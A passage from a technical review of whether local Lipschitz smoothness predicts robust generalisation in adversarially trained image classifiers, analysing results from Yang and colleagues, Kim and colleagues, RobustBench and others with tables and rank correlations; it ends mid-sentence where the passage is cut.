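For example, let σ² = 0.25, the noise level produced by randomly flipping about 6.7% of otherwise predictable ±1 labels. Suppose the clean training loss is 0.04, well below that level.

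| Lρ | Highest possible robust training loss | Smallest possible robust gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 |

A function that has fitted noise has a gap, and smoothness around the training points does not remove it. The minimum gap implied by the lemma is larger for smoother functions, because their loss stays unrealistically low even when an attacker perturbs the training inputs. The first step of the proof uses L only inside the balls around training points, so the largest local Lipschitz constant at those points is enough. The lemma is therefore one of the few results here that apply to the quantity adversarial training lowers. If the training loss is at or above the noise level, the lemma does not imply any gap. Smoothness can therefore help by preventing a network from fitting noise, but it does not remove the gap once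 the network has done so.

The lemma gives only a lower limit on the robust gap, so it does not imply that smoother networks have larger gaps. Suppose one function has Lρ = 0.1, a robust training loss of 0.09 and a robust test loss of 0.30, while another has Lρ = 0.2 and losses of 0.16 and 0.60. Both satisfy the lemma, yet the smoother function has the smaller gap, 0.21 compared with 0.44. An upper limit does not rank networks either, because a network's actual gap can lie anywhere between the two limits.

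More and colleagues combine the forced gap with their upper limit on complexity. A class too simple to produce the gap contains no function that fits the noise, so fitting the noise requires a larger L. For the class of all smooth functions, this gives a constant of order n^(1/d), the same as Wu and colleagues found. When they consider only functions with low robust loss, the limit also depends on the attack radius. They call this second analysis local, meaning that it is restricted to a subset of functions rather than to balls around inputs.

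The combined result gives no useful guarantee for images. It requires the training loss to fall below the noise by more than a constant times n^(−1/d). This difference is below 1, while n^(−1/d) is 0.996 for CIFAR-10 and the constants in the proof are large. More and colleagues report no experiments and leave cross-entropy, the usual loss in adversarial training, to future work.

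## What did the first measurements on adversarially trained networks show?

Generalisation bounds are too loose to predict the generalisation gaps of real image classifiers, so researchers have to train networks and measure them. In 2020 Yang and colleagues did this for ten networks on each of several image datasets. They estimated each network's local Lipschitz constant and compared it with the network's clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the generalisation gap for each. Whether the smoother networks generalised better depends on which networks one compares and which measure one uses.

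### The ten networks

One network had ordinary training, and two were each trained with a penalty on the loss around each training image. Gradient regularisation penalises the steepness of the loss, and local linear regularisation mainly penalises its curvature. The other seven used adversarial training (AT), RST with λ = 0.5, 1 and 2, or TRADES with β = 1, 3 and 6. These seven were by far the most robust on CIFAR-10, and "the seven robust networks" below refers to them.

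Yang and colleagues used a residual network 40 layers deep and ten times the standard width for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a 50-layer residual network for Restricted ImageNet, with pictures cropped to 64 × 64 pixels. They ran the MNIST comparison twice, on a small network with two convolutional layers and a larger one with four. The local Lipschitz constants come from the ten-step search around test points, with the ℓ∞ norm for inputs and the ℓ1 norm for outputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under ten-step PGD at the same radius, unless another attack is named.

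Some of the choices make the results harder to interpret. Each figure comes from a single training run. No network had weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so nothing directly limited the scale of the logits. On CIFAR-10, the RST networks started with a learning rate of 0.001 and all the others with 0.01, so a difference between RST and TRADES could come from the learning rate instead of the loss.

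### The CIFAR-10 results

Accuracies are in per cent and gaps in percentage points. Robust training accuracy is the sum of robust test accuracy and the robust gap.

| Training | Constant | Clean test | Robust test | Clean gap | Robust gap | Robust train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 6.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.53 | 80.74 | 21.32 | 14.16 | 3.94 | 25.26 |
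| Local linear regularisation | 94.68 | 91.44 | 22.05 | 8.56 | 4.50 | 26.55 |
| RST, λ = 0.5 | 20.67 | 85.11 | 39.58 | 14.79 | 36.26 | 75.84 |
| RST, λ = 1 | 23.15 | 84.61 | 40.89 | 15.25 | 41.31 | 82.20 |
| RST, λ = 2 | 23.80 | 83.87 | 41.75 | 15.86 | 43.54 | 85.29 |
| AT | 26.23 | 83.51 | 43.51 | 16.33 | 49.94 | 93.45 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 14.80 | 44.60 | 88.26 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 14.23 | 47.67 | 94.30 |
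| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 14.47 | 42.65 | 91.23 |

The extremes fit the claim about robust accuracy well. The ordinary network has the highest constant and no robustness, while TRADES with β = 6 has the lowest constant and the highest robust accuracy. But gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 have almost the same constant (28.53 and 28.01), and TRADES is twice as robust, so a low constant does not by itself guarantee high robust accuracy.

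Yang and colleagues describe the overall relation in words, but the table is small enough to calculate Spearman's rank correlation by hand. Rank the n networks by constant and again by robust accuracy, and let d be the difference between a network's two ranks. Then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is +1 if the two orders agree, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For the seven robust networks the squared differences add up to 62, so ρ = 1 − 372/336, or about −0.11. The same calculation for the other measures gives:

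| Constant against | All ten networks | Seven robust networks | Sign if smoother is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust test accuracy | −0.68 | −0.11 | − |
| Clean test accuracy | +0.21 | −0.32 | − |
| Robust gap | −0.45 | +0.57 | + |
| Clean gap | −0.43 | +0.68 | + |

Across all ten networks, smoother networks tend to have higher robust accuracy, slightly lower clean accuracy and larger gaps. Among the seven robust networks, smoothness has almost no relation to robust accuracy, and the other relationships reverse, so smoother networks tend to have slightly higher clean accuracy and smaller gaps.

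### Why the sign changes

The relationship between smoothness and the robust gap changes sign when networks that never became robust are included. Robust test accuracy cannot be negative, so the robust gap cannot exceed robust training accuracy. The network trained with gradient regularisation resists the attack on only 25.26% of its training images, so its gap could be at most about 25 points. The ordinary network's gap has to be zero. These two and the network with local linear regularisation also have the three highest constants in the table, so including them adds three networks that are rough but have tiny gaps, which is enough to make smoothness look harmful.

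The same three networks account for most of the correlation with robust accuracy. They are both the roughest and the least robust, so the correlation of −0.68 mainly reflects a difference between two groups of training methods. It is of little use for predicting which network within the robust group will do best.

Within that group, raising β in TRADES lowers the Lipschitz constant from 28.01 to 13.05 and raises robust accuracy from 43.66% to 48.58%. Raising λ in RST also raises robust accuracy, from 39.58% to 41.75%, but it increases the constant from 20.67 to 23.80. One possible reason is that a larger λ makes the whole loss larger, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate and may leave the network with larger logits. The correlation of −0.11 combines these two opposing trends.

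The correlation of −0.11 also depends heavily on which networks are included. It becomes +0.43 without TRADES at β = 6, and −0.43 without RST at λ = 0.5. Even the +0.57 for the robust gap is weak evidence, since seven networks ranked at random would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in five. The seven networks are also not really independent, because six come from two methods at three settings each.

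The published SVHN results suggest that the local Lipschitz constant may vary considerably between training runs. They include two sets of figures for adversarial training without dropout, one with a clean test accuracy of 92.45% and a constant of 13.03, the other with 91.68% and 16.51. These look like two separately trained networks, possibly with different settings. Their robust accuracies under the same strong attack were nearly equal (49.47% and 49.22%), but the second constant is 27% higher than the first. On CIFAR-10, six of the seven robust networks have constants between 20.67 and 28.01, so the highest is only 36% above the lowest. If repeated runs on CIFAR-10 varied as much as the two SVHN networks, the ranking of most of those six could change.

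### Does smoothness hurt generalisation?

Yang and colleagues changed their conclusion between versions of the paper. In the first, they wrote that a small constant is associated with high clean and robust accuracy. For clean accuracy this is doubtful on CIFAR-10, where the two most accurate networks are also the two least smooth. In the later version, they added RST and emphasised the gaps more. They concluded that imposing local smoothness on neural networks, "at least through these methods, appears to hurt generalization instead of helping", whereas a lower constant does help linear classifiers. They proposed combining the robust methods with dropout as a remedy.

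On CIFAR-10, AT raises the clean gap from 6.19 points under ordinary training to 16.33, and the robust gap from zero to 49.94. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) also found that the gap between training and test accuracy increases with the strength of adversarial training, using wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with a hundred classes). But these comparisons change the whole training task. A network that has to classify every point in a ball around each image correctly has much more to fit than one that sees only the original image, and this could widen the gap even if smoothness did no harm.

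The seven robust networks share the same general kind of training, and among them the smoother networks have smaller generalisation gaps, though smoothness may not be the cause. RST with λ = 0.5 has the smallest robust gap, 36.26 points, but also the lowest robust accuracy on both training and test images. In general, the robust gap correlates more strongly with robust training accuracy (ρ = 0.86) than with the local Lipschitz constant, so much of the variation comes from how closely each network fitted the attacked training images.

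The TRADES results support smoothness slightly better because test accuracy also rises. When β increases from 3 to 6, the robust gap shrinks by 5.0 points, with 3.1 coming from lower training accuracy and 1.9 from higher test accuracy.

Yang and colleagues' conclusion also fits some datasets better than others. On the larger MNIST network, the clean gap is 0.49 points with ordinary training, 0.50 with AT and 0.02 with TRADES at β = 6. On Restricted ImageNet, it is 4.25 points with ordinary training and 5.90 with AT, but 3.61 with RST at λ = 1, which gives a local Lipschitz constant about 90 times lower than ordinary training does. Even on CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation, which they list among the methods that generalise much better, has a clean gap of 14.16 points, about the same as TRADES at β = 3. Its robust gap is small because its robust training accuracy is low.

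### Raising β

The TRADES networks come closest to an experiment on smoothness, because β directly controls the weight on flatness and the other settings are the same within each dataset. Each cell in the table gives the values for β = 1, 3 and 6. Robust accuracy here is measured under the multi-targeted attack, the stronger, 20-step one.

| Dataset | Constant | Clean test accuracy (%) | Robust test accuracy (%) |
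|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 9.69 → 7.83 → 2.87 | 99.26 → 98.96 → 97.54 | 96.53 → 96.60 → 93.54 |
| MNIST, larger network | 4.74 → 2.14 → 1.36 | 99.58 → 99.57 → 99.59 | 98.06 → 98.54 → 98.73 |
| SVHN | 18.75 → 10.15 → 5.20 | 92.45 → 91.85 → 91.83 | 46.40 → 49.41 → 52.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.01 → 22.42 → 13.05 | 84.96 → 85.55 → 84.46 | 42.22 → 44.53 → 46.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 2,144.66 → 396.67 → 200.90 | 92.27 → 90.75 → 88.92 | 79.46 → 82.00 → 81.90 |

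The constant falls at every step, but robust accuracy doesn't always rise. On CIFAR-10, the second increase in β lowers the constant by more than the first but raises robust accuracy by less. On Restricted ImageNet, it halves the constant and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points, without improving robust accuracy. On the small MNIST network, both clean and robust accuracy fall. UCSD ML's blog post attributes such losses to underfitting, where the network no longer fits even its training data well, and concludes that the smallest possible constant is not the best one.

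The two MNIST networks support that explanation. The small network's clean training accuracy falls from 99.81% at β = 1 to 97.50% at β = 6, where its clean test accuracy is almost the same. The larger network still has 99.61% clean training accuracy at β = 6, and its robust accuracy is the highest of all ten. The same penalty can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the network has enough capacity to be flat around each image and still separate the classes.

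### The reviewers' counterexamples

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues objected that several networks contradict the statement that the more robust methods are also the smoothest. The clearest example is the small MNIST network. Training it with TRADES at β = 6 makes it smoother than training it with AT, with a local Lipschitz constant of 2.87 rather than 8.84, but also less robust, with a robust accuracy of 93.68% rather than 97.21%.

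Lower clean accuracy explains only half of that difference. The attack also overturns more of the answers that were right to begin with, 3.86% of test images with TRADES against 2.10% with AT. The constant times the radius, which limits how far the ten logits together can move, averages 0.29 for TRADES and 0.88 for AT, if the search found the true maxima. The TRADES network loses more correct answers even though its logits can move much less, so it probably has many more images with very small margins, which the constant does not measure.

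The reviewer also pointed out that, on Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 is less smooth but more robust than RST with λ = 0.5 or λ = 1. Its local Lipschitz constant is six times that of RST with λ = 1 (2,144.66 against 355.43), while the robust accuracies are 79.90% for TRADES and 79.69% for RST. With 10,150 test images, that difference of 0.21 points is well within sampling error.

After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer kept the original rating and wrote that many of the concerns remained. NeurIPS accepted the paper. The meta-reviewer mentions the criticism of how Yang and colleagues implemented the smoothness criterion and hopes that it will encourage other ways of ensuring smoothness.

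*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) later showed a similar mismatch. Adversarial training methods gave lower local Lipschitz constants than ordinary training, but on CIFAR-100 the paper's proposed method had a relatively large constant and the highest worst-case accuracy of all the methods compared. This accuracy was measured at the points where the output changed fastest relative to the input. Those need not be the points most likely to be misclassified, so it isn't quite robust accuracy in the usual sense.

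### What a stronger attack changed

Another reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper objected that ten-step PGD is too weak to measure true robustness. The appendix largely answers this with results from a stronger, multi-targeted attack. On CIFAR-10 this attack lowers the accuracy of the seven robust networks by 1.4 to 2.5 points. TRADES with β = 6 loses the most, which cuts its lead over AT from 5.1 points to 3.9. The order of the seven stays the same, and the only change among all ten networks is the swap already described between local linear and gradient regularisation.

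The correlations therefore barely move. Against robust accuracy they are −0.70 for all ten networks and −0.11 for the seven, and against the robust gap −0.52 and +0.43. The multi-targeted tables also make it possible to calculate the correlations for the seven robust networks on every dataset under one attack:

| Dataset | Constant against robust accuracy | Constant against robust gap |
|---|---|---|
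| MNIST, small network | +0.43 | +0.82 |
| MNIST, larger network | −0.89 | +0.96 |
| SVHN | −0.68 | +0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.11 | +0.43 |
| Restricted ImageNet | −0.39 | +0.11 |

Smoother networks tend to have smaller robust gaps in all five rows and higher robust accuracy in four, though several of the correlations are close to zero. The smoothest of the seven versions of the small MNIST network has by far the smallest robust gap, 0.39 points, but also the lowest robust accuracy. On the larger network, smoothness correlates with both a smaller gap and higher accuracy.

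The second reviewer accepted the evaluation after reading the appendix but still wanted a comparison with early stopping. Its absence is a serious problem for interpreting the gaps between training and test accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks for 120 epochs, or passes through the training set, and first cut the learning rate at epoch 40. Rice and colleagues had found that robust test accuracy peaks soon after the first cut and then declines. Yang and colleagues cite their finding that early stopping helps to some degree, but don't report whether they stopped any of their own training runs early. AT ended with 93.45% robust accuracy on training images and 43.51% on test images, as robust overfitting would produce. Part of every robust gap in the table may therefore come from training too long. If TRADES with a large β overfits less over the last 80 epochs, that would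 make its gap smaller whether or not its lower local Lipschitz constant contributed.

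## Does the relation hold across many networks, and do other measures predict better?

Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the local Lipschitz constant and more than a dozen other measures predict the robust gap. They stopped training half of the networks early, so the networks vary in how much robust overfitting they show.

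### 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues varied eight settings in every combination. The last two columns show how the local Lipschitz constant correlates with the robust gap and with robust test accuracy when that setting is held fixed.

| Setting | Options | Robust gap | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, or a wide residual network with 28 or 34 layers | −0.24 | −0.39 |
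| Training method | Ordinary, AT, TRADES or MART | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Attack steps in training | 1 or 10 | −0.01 | −0.40 |
| Optimiser | With or without adversarial weight perturbation | −0.24 | −0.38 |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 or 256 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| Data augmentation | None, or random crops and flips | −0.20 | −0.43 |
| Extra training images | No or yes | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Early stopping | No or yes | −0.21 | −0.31 |

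MART is a variant of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified examples, and adversarial weight perturbation also trains the network against small damaging changes to its weights. The full grid has 1,536 combinations. Ordinary training involves no attack, so the number of attack steps doesn't apply to it. This leaves 1,344 networks, one per distinct combination, of which 192 are ordinarily trained.

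The attack was ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Robust gaps ranged from 0 to about 70 percentage points. Some networks resisted the attack on every training image, but none resisted it on more than about 65% of test images.

Kim and colleagues estimated the constant using a ten-step search and the same ratio as Yang and colleagues, with the ℓ∞ norm for inputs and the ℓ1 norm for outputs. They averaged the ratio over the training images, whereas Yang and colleagues used test images.

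They measured correlation with Kendall's τ. For every pair of networks, check whether the one with the higher constant also has the larger gap. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, then for n networks

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A positive τ means that smoother networks tend to have smaller gaps. Over all 1,344 networks, τ was −0.23, so the smoother network had the larger robust gap in about six pairs out of ten. For robust test accuracy, τ was −0.40, so the smoother network was more robust in about seven pairs out of ten. The ten CIFAR-10 networks of Yang and colleagues give similar values on the same scale, −0.29 and −0.47.

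### Why the smoother networks had larger gaps

As with Yang and colleagues' ten networks, much of the negative correlation with the gap probably comes from rough networks that never became robust and so have almost no gap. If the 192 ordinary networks had the highest constants and the smallest gaps, and smoothness were unrelated to the gap among the other 1,152, τ would still be about −0.25. About 24.5% of all pairs contain one network from each group, and every such pair would count as a disagreement.

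This can't be the full explanation, because the correlation still averages −0.15 when the training method is fixed. One-step training may explain some of the remaining correlation. It sometimes fails suddenly, leaving a network that resists the one-step attack but has little robustness to PGD, even on its training images. Such a network has a small gap and is probably rough. In pairs of networks that differ only in the number of attack steps, the smoother one had the larger gap about 74% of the time and the higher robust test accuracy about 85% of the time. When the number of steps is fixed, the correlation with the gap averages only −0.01.

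Kim and colleagues also repeated the analysis on robust networks alone, which they defined as those with an average cross-entropy of at most 1.5 on attacked training images. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would score 2.30. Among the robust networks, τ between the constant and the robust gap was 0.04, and with one setting fixed it averaged between 0.01 and 0.17. Smoothness therefore barely predicts which of two robust networks has the smaller gap.

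The paper interprets these results in two ways. According to its list of key findings, making a network smoother beyond a certain point can harm robust generalisation. According to its detailed discussion, the experiments do not show that local Lipschitzness itself is harmful. There the paper also criticises the opposite conclusion of Yang and colleagues for relying on fewer than 20 networks and only on test images. The second interpretation fits the value of 0.04 better.

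Measuring the constant at training images may hide a relationship, however. If flatness around those images doesn't carry over to new ones, a low constant there could be a sign of overfitting. The results for data augmentation fit this explanation. Among robust networks that differed only in augmentation, τ averaged −0.46, so the smoother network usually had the larger gap. Without augmentation, a network trains on exactly the same images in every epoch, which makes them easier to memorise. On test images, the seven robust networks of Yang and colleagues gave a τ of +0.43, though seven networks are too few to be conclusive.

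The correlation with robust test accuracy is steadier, but it also depends on how the networks were trained. When the networks are split into those stopped early and those trained to the end, τ has a mean of −0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.31 across the two groups. So τ is −0.62 in one group and 0.00 in the other, but the published averages don't show which is which.

### Smoothness in published robust networks

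Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, collected robust networks that other researchers had published, and measured their accuracy with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks that is usually stronger than ten-step PGD. They also measured how smooth the networks were. Their search moves two points at once:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\ \max_{u,\,v\,\in\,B_i}\ \frac{\|f(u)-f(v)\|_1}{\|u-v\|_\infty}$$

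Here Bᵢ is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the i-th image. The true value of this two-point constant is always at least as large as the true value of the constant Yang and colleagues used. Croce and colleagues ran the search for 50 steps at radius 8/255 and averaged over 256 images. They did not say whether the images came from the training or the test set.

Croce and colleagues applied the formula to the whole network and to the part up to each layer. Among networks with the same 28-layer architecture, the ordinary network was the roughest at every layer. Two of the most robust networks were the smoothest at the output but the second and third roughest in the middle layers, so a network can be smooth overall without being especially smooth in its middle layers. They suggest that the activation function may be responsible, since these two networks used Swish instead of ReLU.

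To remove differences in scale, they also divided each output by its ℓ2 length before computing the ratio, so multiplying all the logits by ten would not change the ratio. After this normalisation, the robust networks had constants of the same order of magnitude at every layer, including the two that had looked rough in the middle.

The same paper also reports that most of the ℓ∞-robust networks were underconfident, meaning they gave their predictions a lower probability than their accuracy warranted. Correcting this required scaling their logits up, while the ordinary network's logits had to be scaled down. Adversarial training thus seems to produce smaller logits as well as greater robustness, which would explain part of the drop in the unscaled constant relative to ordinary training.

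For a larger set of networks with various architectures, Croce and colleagues plotted the unscaled local Lipschitz constant at the output against robust accuracy. They describe a clear relationship that confirms Yang and colleagues' findings, but they give no correlation coefficient. The plot doesn't show whether smoother networks also have higher clean accuracy or smaller generalisation gaps.

### Stronger adversarial training and larger gaps

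When *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* relates the generalisation gap, apparently on clean images, to the strength of adversarial training, it measures strength by the "robustified intensity". At training step t this is

$$I_t=\frac{\max_{(x,y)}\big\|\nabla_\theta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\big\|}{\max_{(x,y)}\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f(x),y)\big\|}$$

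where θ stands for all the network's weights. The top is the largest weight gradient that any single example produces during adversarial training, and the bottom is the same quantity in a separate run of ordinary training. In practice, both maxima are taken over a small batch of examples. The ratio is usually above 1. To get one figure for a whole run, the paper averages the fourth powers of the ratios and takes the fourth root.

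The intensity rose with both the attack radius and robust accuracy, and the gap rose with the intensity under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

The paper's explanation is based on stability. A training step moves the weights along the gradient, so if one example can produce a large gradient, replacing that example can change the trained network a lot. An algorithm whose result barely depends on any single example must have a small generalisation gap. Adversarial training loosens this guarantee because its gradients are larger. The theory gives only an upper limit on the gap, so the evidence that gaps grow comes from the experiments.

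The intensity measures how sensitive the loss is to the weights, not to the input, so it is not a Lipschitz constant. Training with a larger radius would probably lower the local Lipschitz constant too. If so, the smoother networks in these experiments would have larger clean gaps. But the larger radius would have caused both changes, and it also makes the training task harder.

### Ordinary networks of increasing width

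The clearest evidence that smoothness and generalisation go together comes from networks trained without adversarial training. Gamba and colleagues trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sometimes after replacing up to 20% of the training labels with random ones. They used no explicit regularisation and kept the learning rate fixed so that width would be the main difference between networks.

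As the networks got wider, their clean test error fell, rose to a peak, then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak came at about the smallest width at which the network could fit every training label, including the wrong ones. With 20% random labels on CIFAR-10, that width was 14 feature maps in the first stage of the convolutional network and 5 in the first stage of the ResNet.

The empirical Lipschitz constant, here the root mean square of the ℓ2 slopes at training points, peaked at about the same width and then fell along with the test error. The product of layer norms showed the same pattern, as did slopes measured at test images and even at random noise. The wide networks' smoothness therefore extended beyond the images they had memorised. Vision transformers, which have a different architecture, behaved similarly.

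Beyond the peak, training accuracy is 100%, so lower test error also means a smaller clean gap. The relation reverses for the narrowest networks, because the constant rises with width while test error falls. In every training run, the constant starts near zero, when the network's predictions are no better than chance, and rises as the network fits the data. So among networks that fit their training data perfectly, the smoother ones generalise better on clean images, but a low constant may just mean that a network has not learned much.

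Gamba and colleagues connect this pattern to training by proving that a network's input gradients can't be large unless its weight gradients are too. The argument is simplest for one logit f. Let W₁ be the first layer's weight matrix and g the gradient of f with respect to that layer's output before the activation function.

1. A change in x reaches the first layer's output through W₁, so the input gradient is W₁ᵀg. Its length is at most ‖W₁‖‖g‖.
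2. A change in one weight of W₁ is multiplied by one coordinate of x, so the gradient with respect to W₁ is gxᵀ. Its length is ‖g‖‖x‖.
3. The length of the input gradient is therefore at most ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ times that of the gradient with respect to W₁. Including the other weights can only make the weight gradient longer.

Squaring and averaging over the training set gives

$$\frac{x_{\min}^2}{\|W_1\|^2}\ \mathbb E\,\|\nabla_x f\|^2\ \le\ \mathbb E\,\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2$$

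where x_min is the length of the shortest training input. For example, take f(x) = w₂ ReLU(w₁x) with w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0.5 and x = 2. The slope in x is 1.5, and the derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are 1 and 6. The left side is (4/9) × 2.25 = 1 and the right side is 1 + 36 = 37.

For a given size of W₁, small weight gradients thus imply small input gradients, so if training settles where the function barely responds to changes in the weights, it will also respond little to changes in the input. Gamba and colleagues prove a related result for the squared loss, in which the curvature of the loss around a minimum limits the input gradients of the loss. In their experiments, this curvature also peaked at the width where test error was highest.

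There are good reasons to doubt that the pattern carries over to adversarial training. The inequality only works in one direction, so a network can have small input gradients and large weight gradients, as the example shows. Adversarial training may well produce this combination, since it flattens the network around its inputs while increasing the largest weight gradients, as *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* found. It also makes networks smooth for a different reason. A wide ordinary network becomes smooth as a by-product of fitting its data easily, whereas adversarial training directly pushes a network to be smooth around its training images. Finally, Gamba and colleagues measured clean test error, not robustness, and a network can be smoother than others of similar width without resisting PGD at all.

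### Rival measures

The inequality is a reason to look for flatness in weight space, meaning that a network's loss changes little when its weights change. David Stutz and colleagues proposed one measure of this, average flatness, in 2021. It is the average rise in loss on attacked images when random noise is added to the trained weights in proportion to the size of each layer. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp network. Kim and colleagues computed this and other measures on the training images and found the following values of τ. The "matched" column compares only networks whose losses on attacked training images differ by less than 0.1.

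| Measure | Robust gap, all networks | Robust gap, robust networks | Robust gap, matched | Robust test accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on attacked images | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.58 |
| Probability margin on attacked images | +0.79 | +0.76 | +0.13 | +0.60 |
| Input gradient of the loss | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Path norm | +0.35 | +0.63 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | +0.06 | +0.32 |
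| Sensitivity of attacked error to weight noise | +0.59 | +0.26 | −0.19 | +0.61 |
| Average flatness | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.42 |
| TRADES penalty | −0.45 | −0.31 | −0.09 | −0.45 |
| Product of layer norms | −0.13 | −0.09 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | +0.04 | −0.11 | −0.40 |

Average flatness predicts the gap no better than the Lipschitz constant does. Across all networks, sharper networks had smaller gaps, the opposite of the expected relation, and among robust networks the relation is weak. Like the Lipschitz constant, flatness is more closely related to robust accuracy than to the gap.

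The other measure of weight noise is the reciprocal of the largest amount of noise that raises the error on attacked images by less than 0.1. It mostly separates robust networks from non-robust ones. If an attack already succeeds on almost every image, noise can hardly raise the error further, so the measure is very low for any network that isn't robust. Its correlation with the gap is 0.59 across all networks, which makes it seem much better than the first measure, but the correlation drops to 0.26 within the robust group.

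Two other curvature measures, which Kim and colleagues did not test, are the weight-curvature index and effective dimensionality. The weight-curvature index combines the size of the weight matrices with the curvature of the loss. Effective dimensionality counts the directions in weight space along which the loss curves noticeably:

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}$$

Here the λᵢ are the curvatures and z is a threshold the user chooses. With curvatures of 100, 100 and 0.01 and z = 1, the sum is about 2. Any measure of this kind has a scale problem similar to the Lipschitz constant's. Multiplying one ReLU layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged but changes the curvatures.

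Margins are more informative than flatness. The probability margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. Networks with larger margins on attacked training images had larger robust gaps (τ = 0.79), because a large margin on a training image means that the network has fitted it closely. These networks also had higher robust test accuracy (τ = 0.60), so aiming only for a small gap would favour worse networks.

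Boundary thickness comes closer to measuring a margin in input space. It measures the distance, between an image and an adversarial version of it, over which the difference between the two classes' probabilities stays in a set range. Its correlation with the gap is almost zero across all networks but fairly strong (−0.50) among robust ones, where thicker boundaries go with smaller gaps. It also predicts the gap better when all the networks use AT than when TRADES and MART are included. Once the training loss is matched, however, the correlation is only 0.06.

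The input gradient of the loss holds up best as a predictor of the gap. It is the ℓ2 length of the loss gradient at a clean training image. Networks with larger gradients had smaller gaps, even though the gradient looks like another measure of smoothness. With two classes, it equals the slope of the logit difference multiplied by one minus the probability of the correct class. If the slope is 5, the gradient is 2 at a probability of 0.6 but only 0.05 at 0.99. A small gradient may therefore only mean that the network is confident in its training labels. Confidence on clean images doesn't fully explain this relation, though. Among matched networks, the gap has a correlation of −0.35 with the input gradient but only 0.03 with the clean training loss.

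Kim and colleagues checked their results on more than 100 networks from RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They name several margin measures and the input gradient as consistent predictors of the robust gap across all three datasets, but don't make that claim for the Lipschitz constant.

### What a fair test of prediction requires

A measure should predict the robust gap better than the simplest available predictor, which is how well the network fits its attacked training images. Kim and colleagues used the loss on those images as a baseline and fitted a linear formula that predicts the gap from this loss and one other measure. Among robust networks, the formula explained 87% of the variation in the gap when the other measure was the Lipschitz constant. It also explained 87% with the number of parameters, which took only three different values, and 91% with the input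 gradient. With some measures it explained 86%, so the baseline alone can't have explained more than about that much.

Matching networks by training robustness is a stricter test. If two networks have the same robust training accuracy, the one with the larger gap must have the lower robust test accuracy, so predicting the gap also predicts robust test accuracy. With attacked training loss matched to within 0.1, τ between the Lipschitz constant and the gap was −0.11. The loss itself still had a correlation of −0.12 with the gap, which is at least as strong, so the small remaining differences in loss could account for the result. Networks with the same average loss can still differ in accuracy, so the matching isn't exact. But the result suggests that much of the relation between smoothness and robust test accuracy reflects how well adversarial training worked on the training images.

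To test whether the prediction also works on networks not used to fit the formula, Kim and colleagues divided their networks into five groups, fitted a formula on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. They added measures one at a time, choosing the most useful at each stage. Attacked training loss alone gave an average τ of 0.72 between predicted and actual gaps. Adding the input gradient raised it to 0.77, then a measure of sensitivity to weight noise raised it to 0.81, and the input gradient at attacked images raised it to 0.82. The Lipschitz constant was not among these four measures, and using every measure gave no further improvement.

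Even this test may be too easy. Kim and colleagues don't say how they divided the networks. If they did it at random, nearly every network in the test group would have closely resembled some in the other four groups, differing only in batch size, for example. Holding out an entire training method, architecture or dataset would be a harder and more informative test. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* shows how much the choice of datasets can matter for ordinary networks. Some measures ranked networks quite reliably in 90% of the settings tested on SVHN, but none did so across SVHN and CIFAR-10 together.

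Repeated training runs would also be needed, because Kim and colleagues have only one network for each combination of settings and so can't separate the effect of a setting from chance variation between runs. Checking stability under small changes to training, as *Position* proposes, would also help show whether the constant reflects a real cause.

Robust test accuracy is harder to predict than the gap. In Kim and colleagues' linear regressions, the formula with the Lipschitz constant explained 16% of the variation in robust test accuracy, and the one with the sensitivity of attacked error to weight noise explained 48%. Kim and colleagues measured the constant only at training images, and it might predict better when measured at new ones. Yang and colleagues measured it at test images but did not match their networks for robust training accuracy. Because computing the constant requires no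 labels, a researcher could estimate it on new, unlabelled images for networks matched in this way, then measure their robust accuracy on a separate test set.

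## What does dropout do to smoothness and generalisation?

Yang and colleagues varied the use of dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off units during training, to check whether the local Lipschitz constant and the test results change together. This tests more directly whether smoothness causes better generalisation than correlations across trained networks, which can't show causation.

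### How dropout works

With a dropout rate of q, each training step goes as follows.
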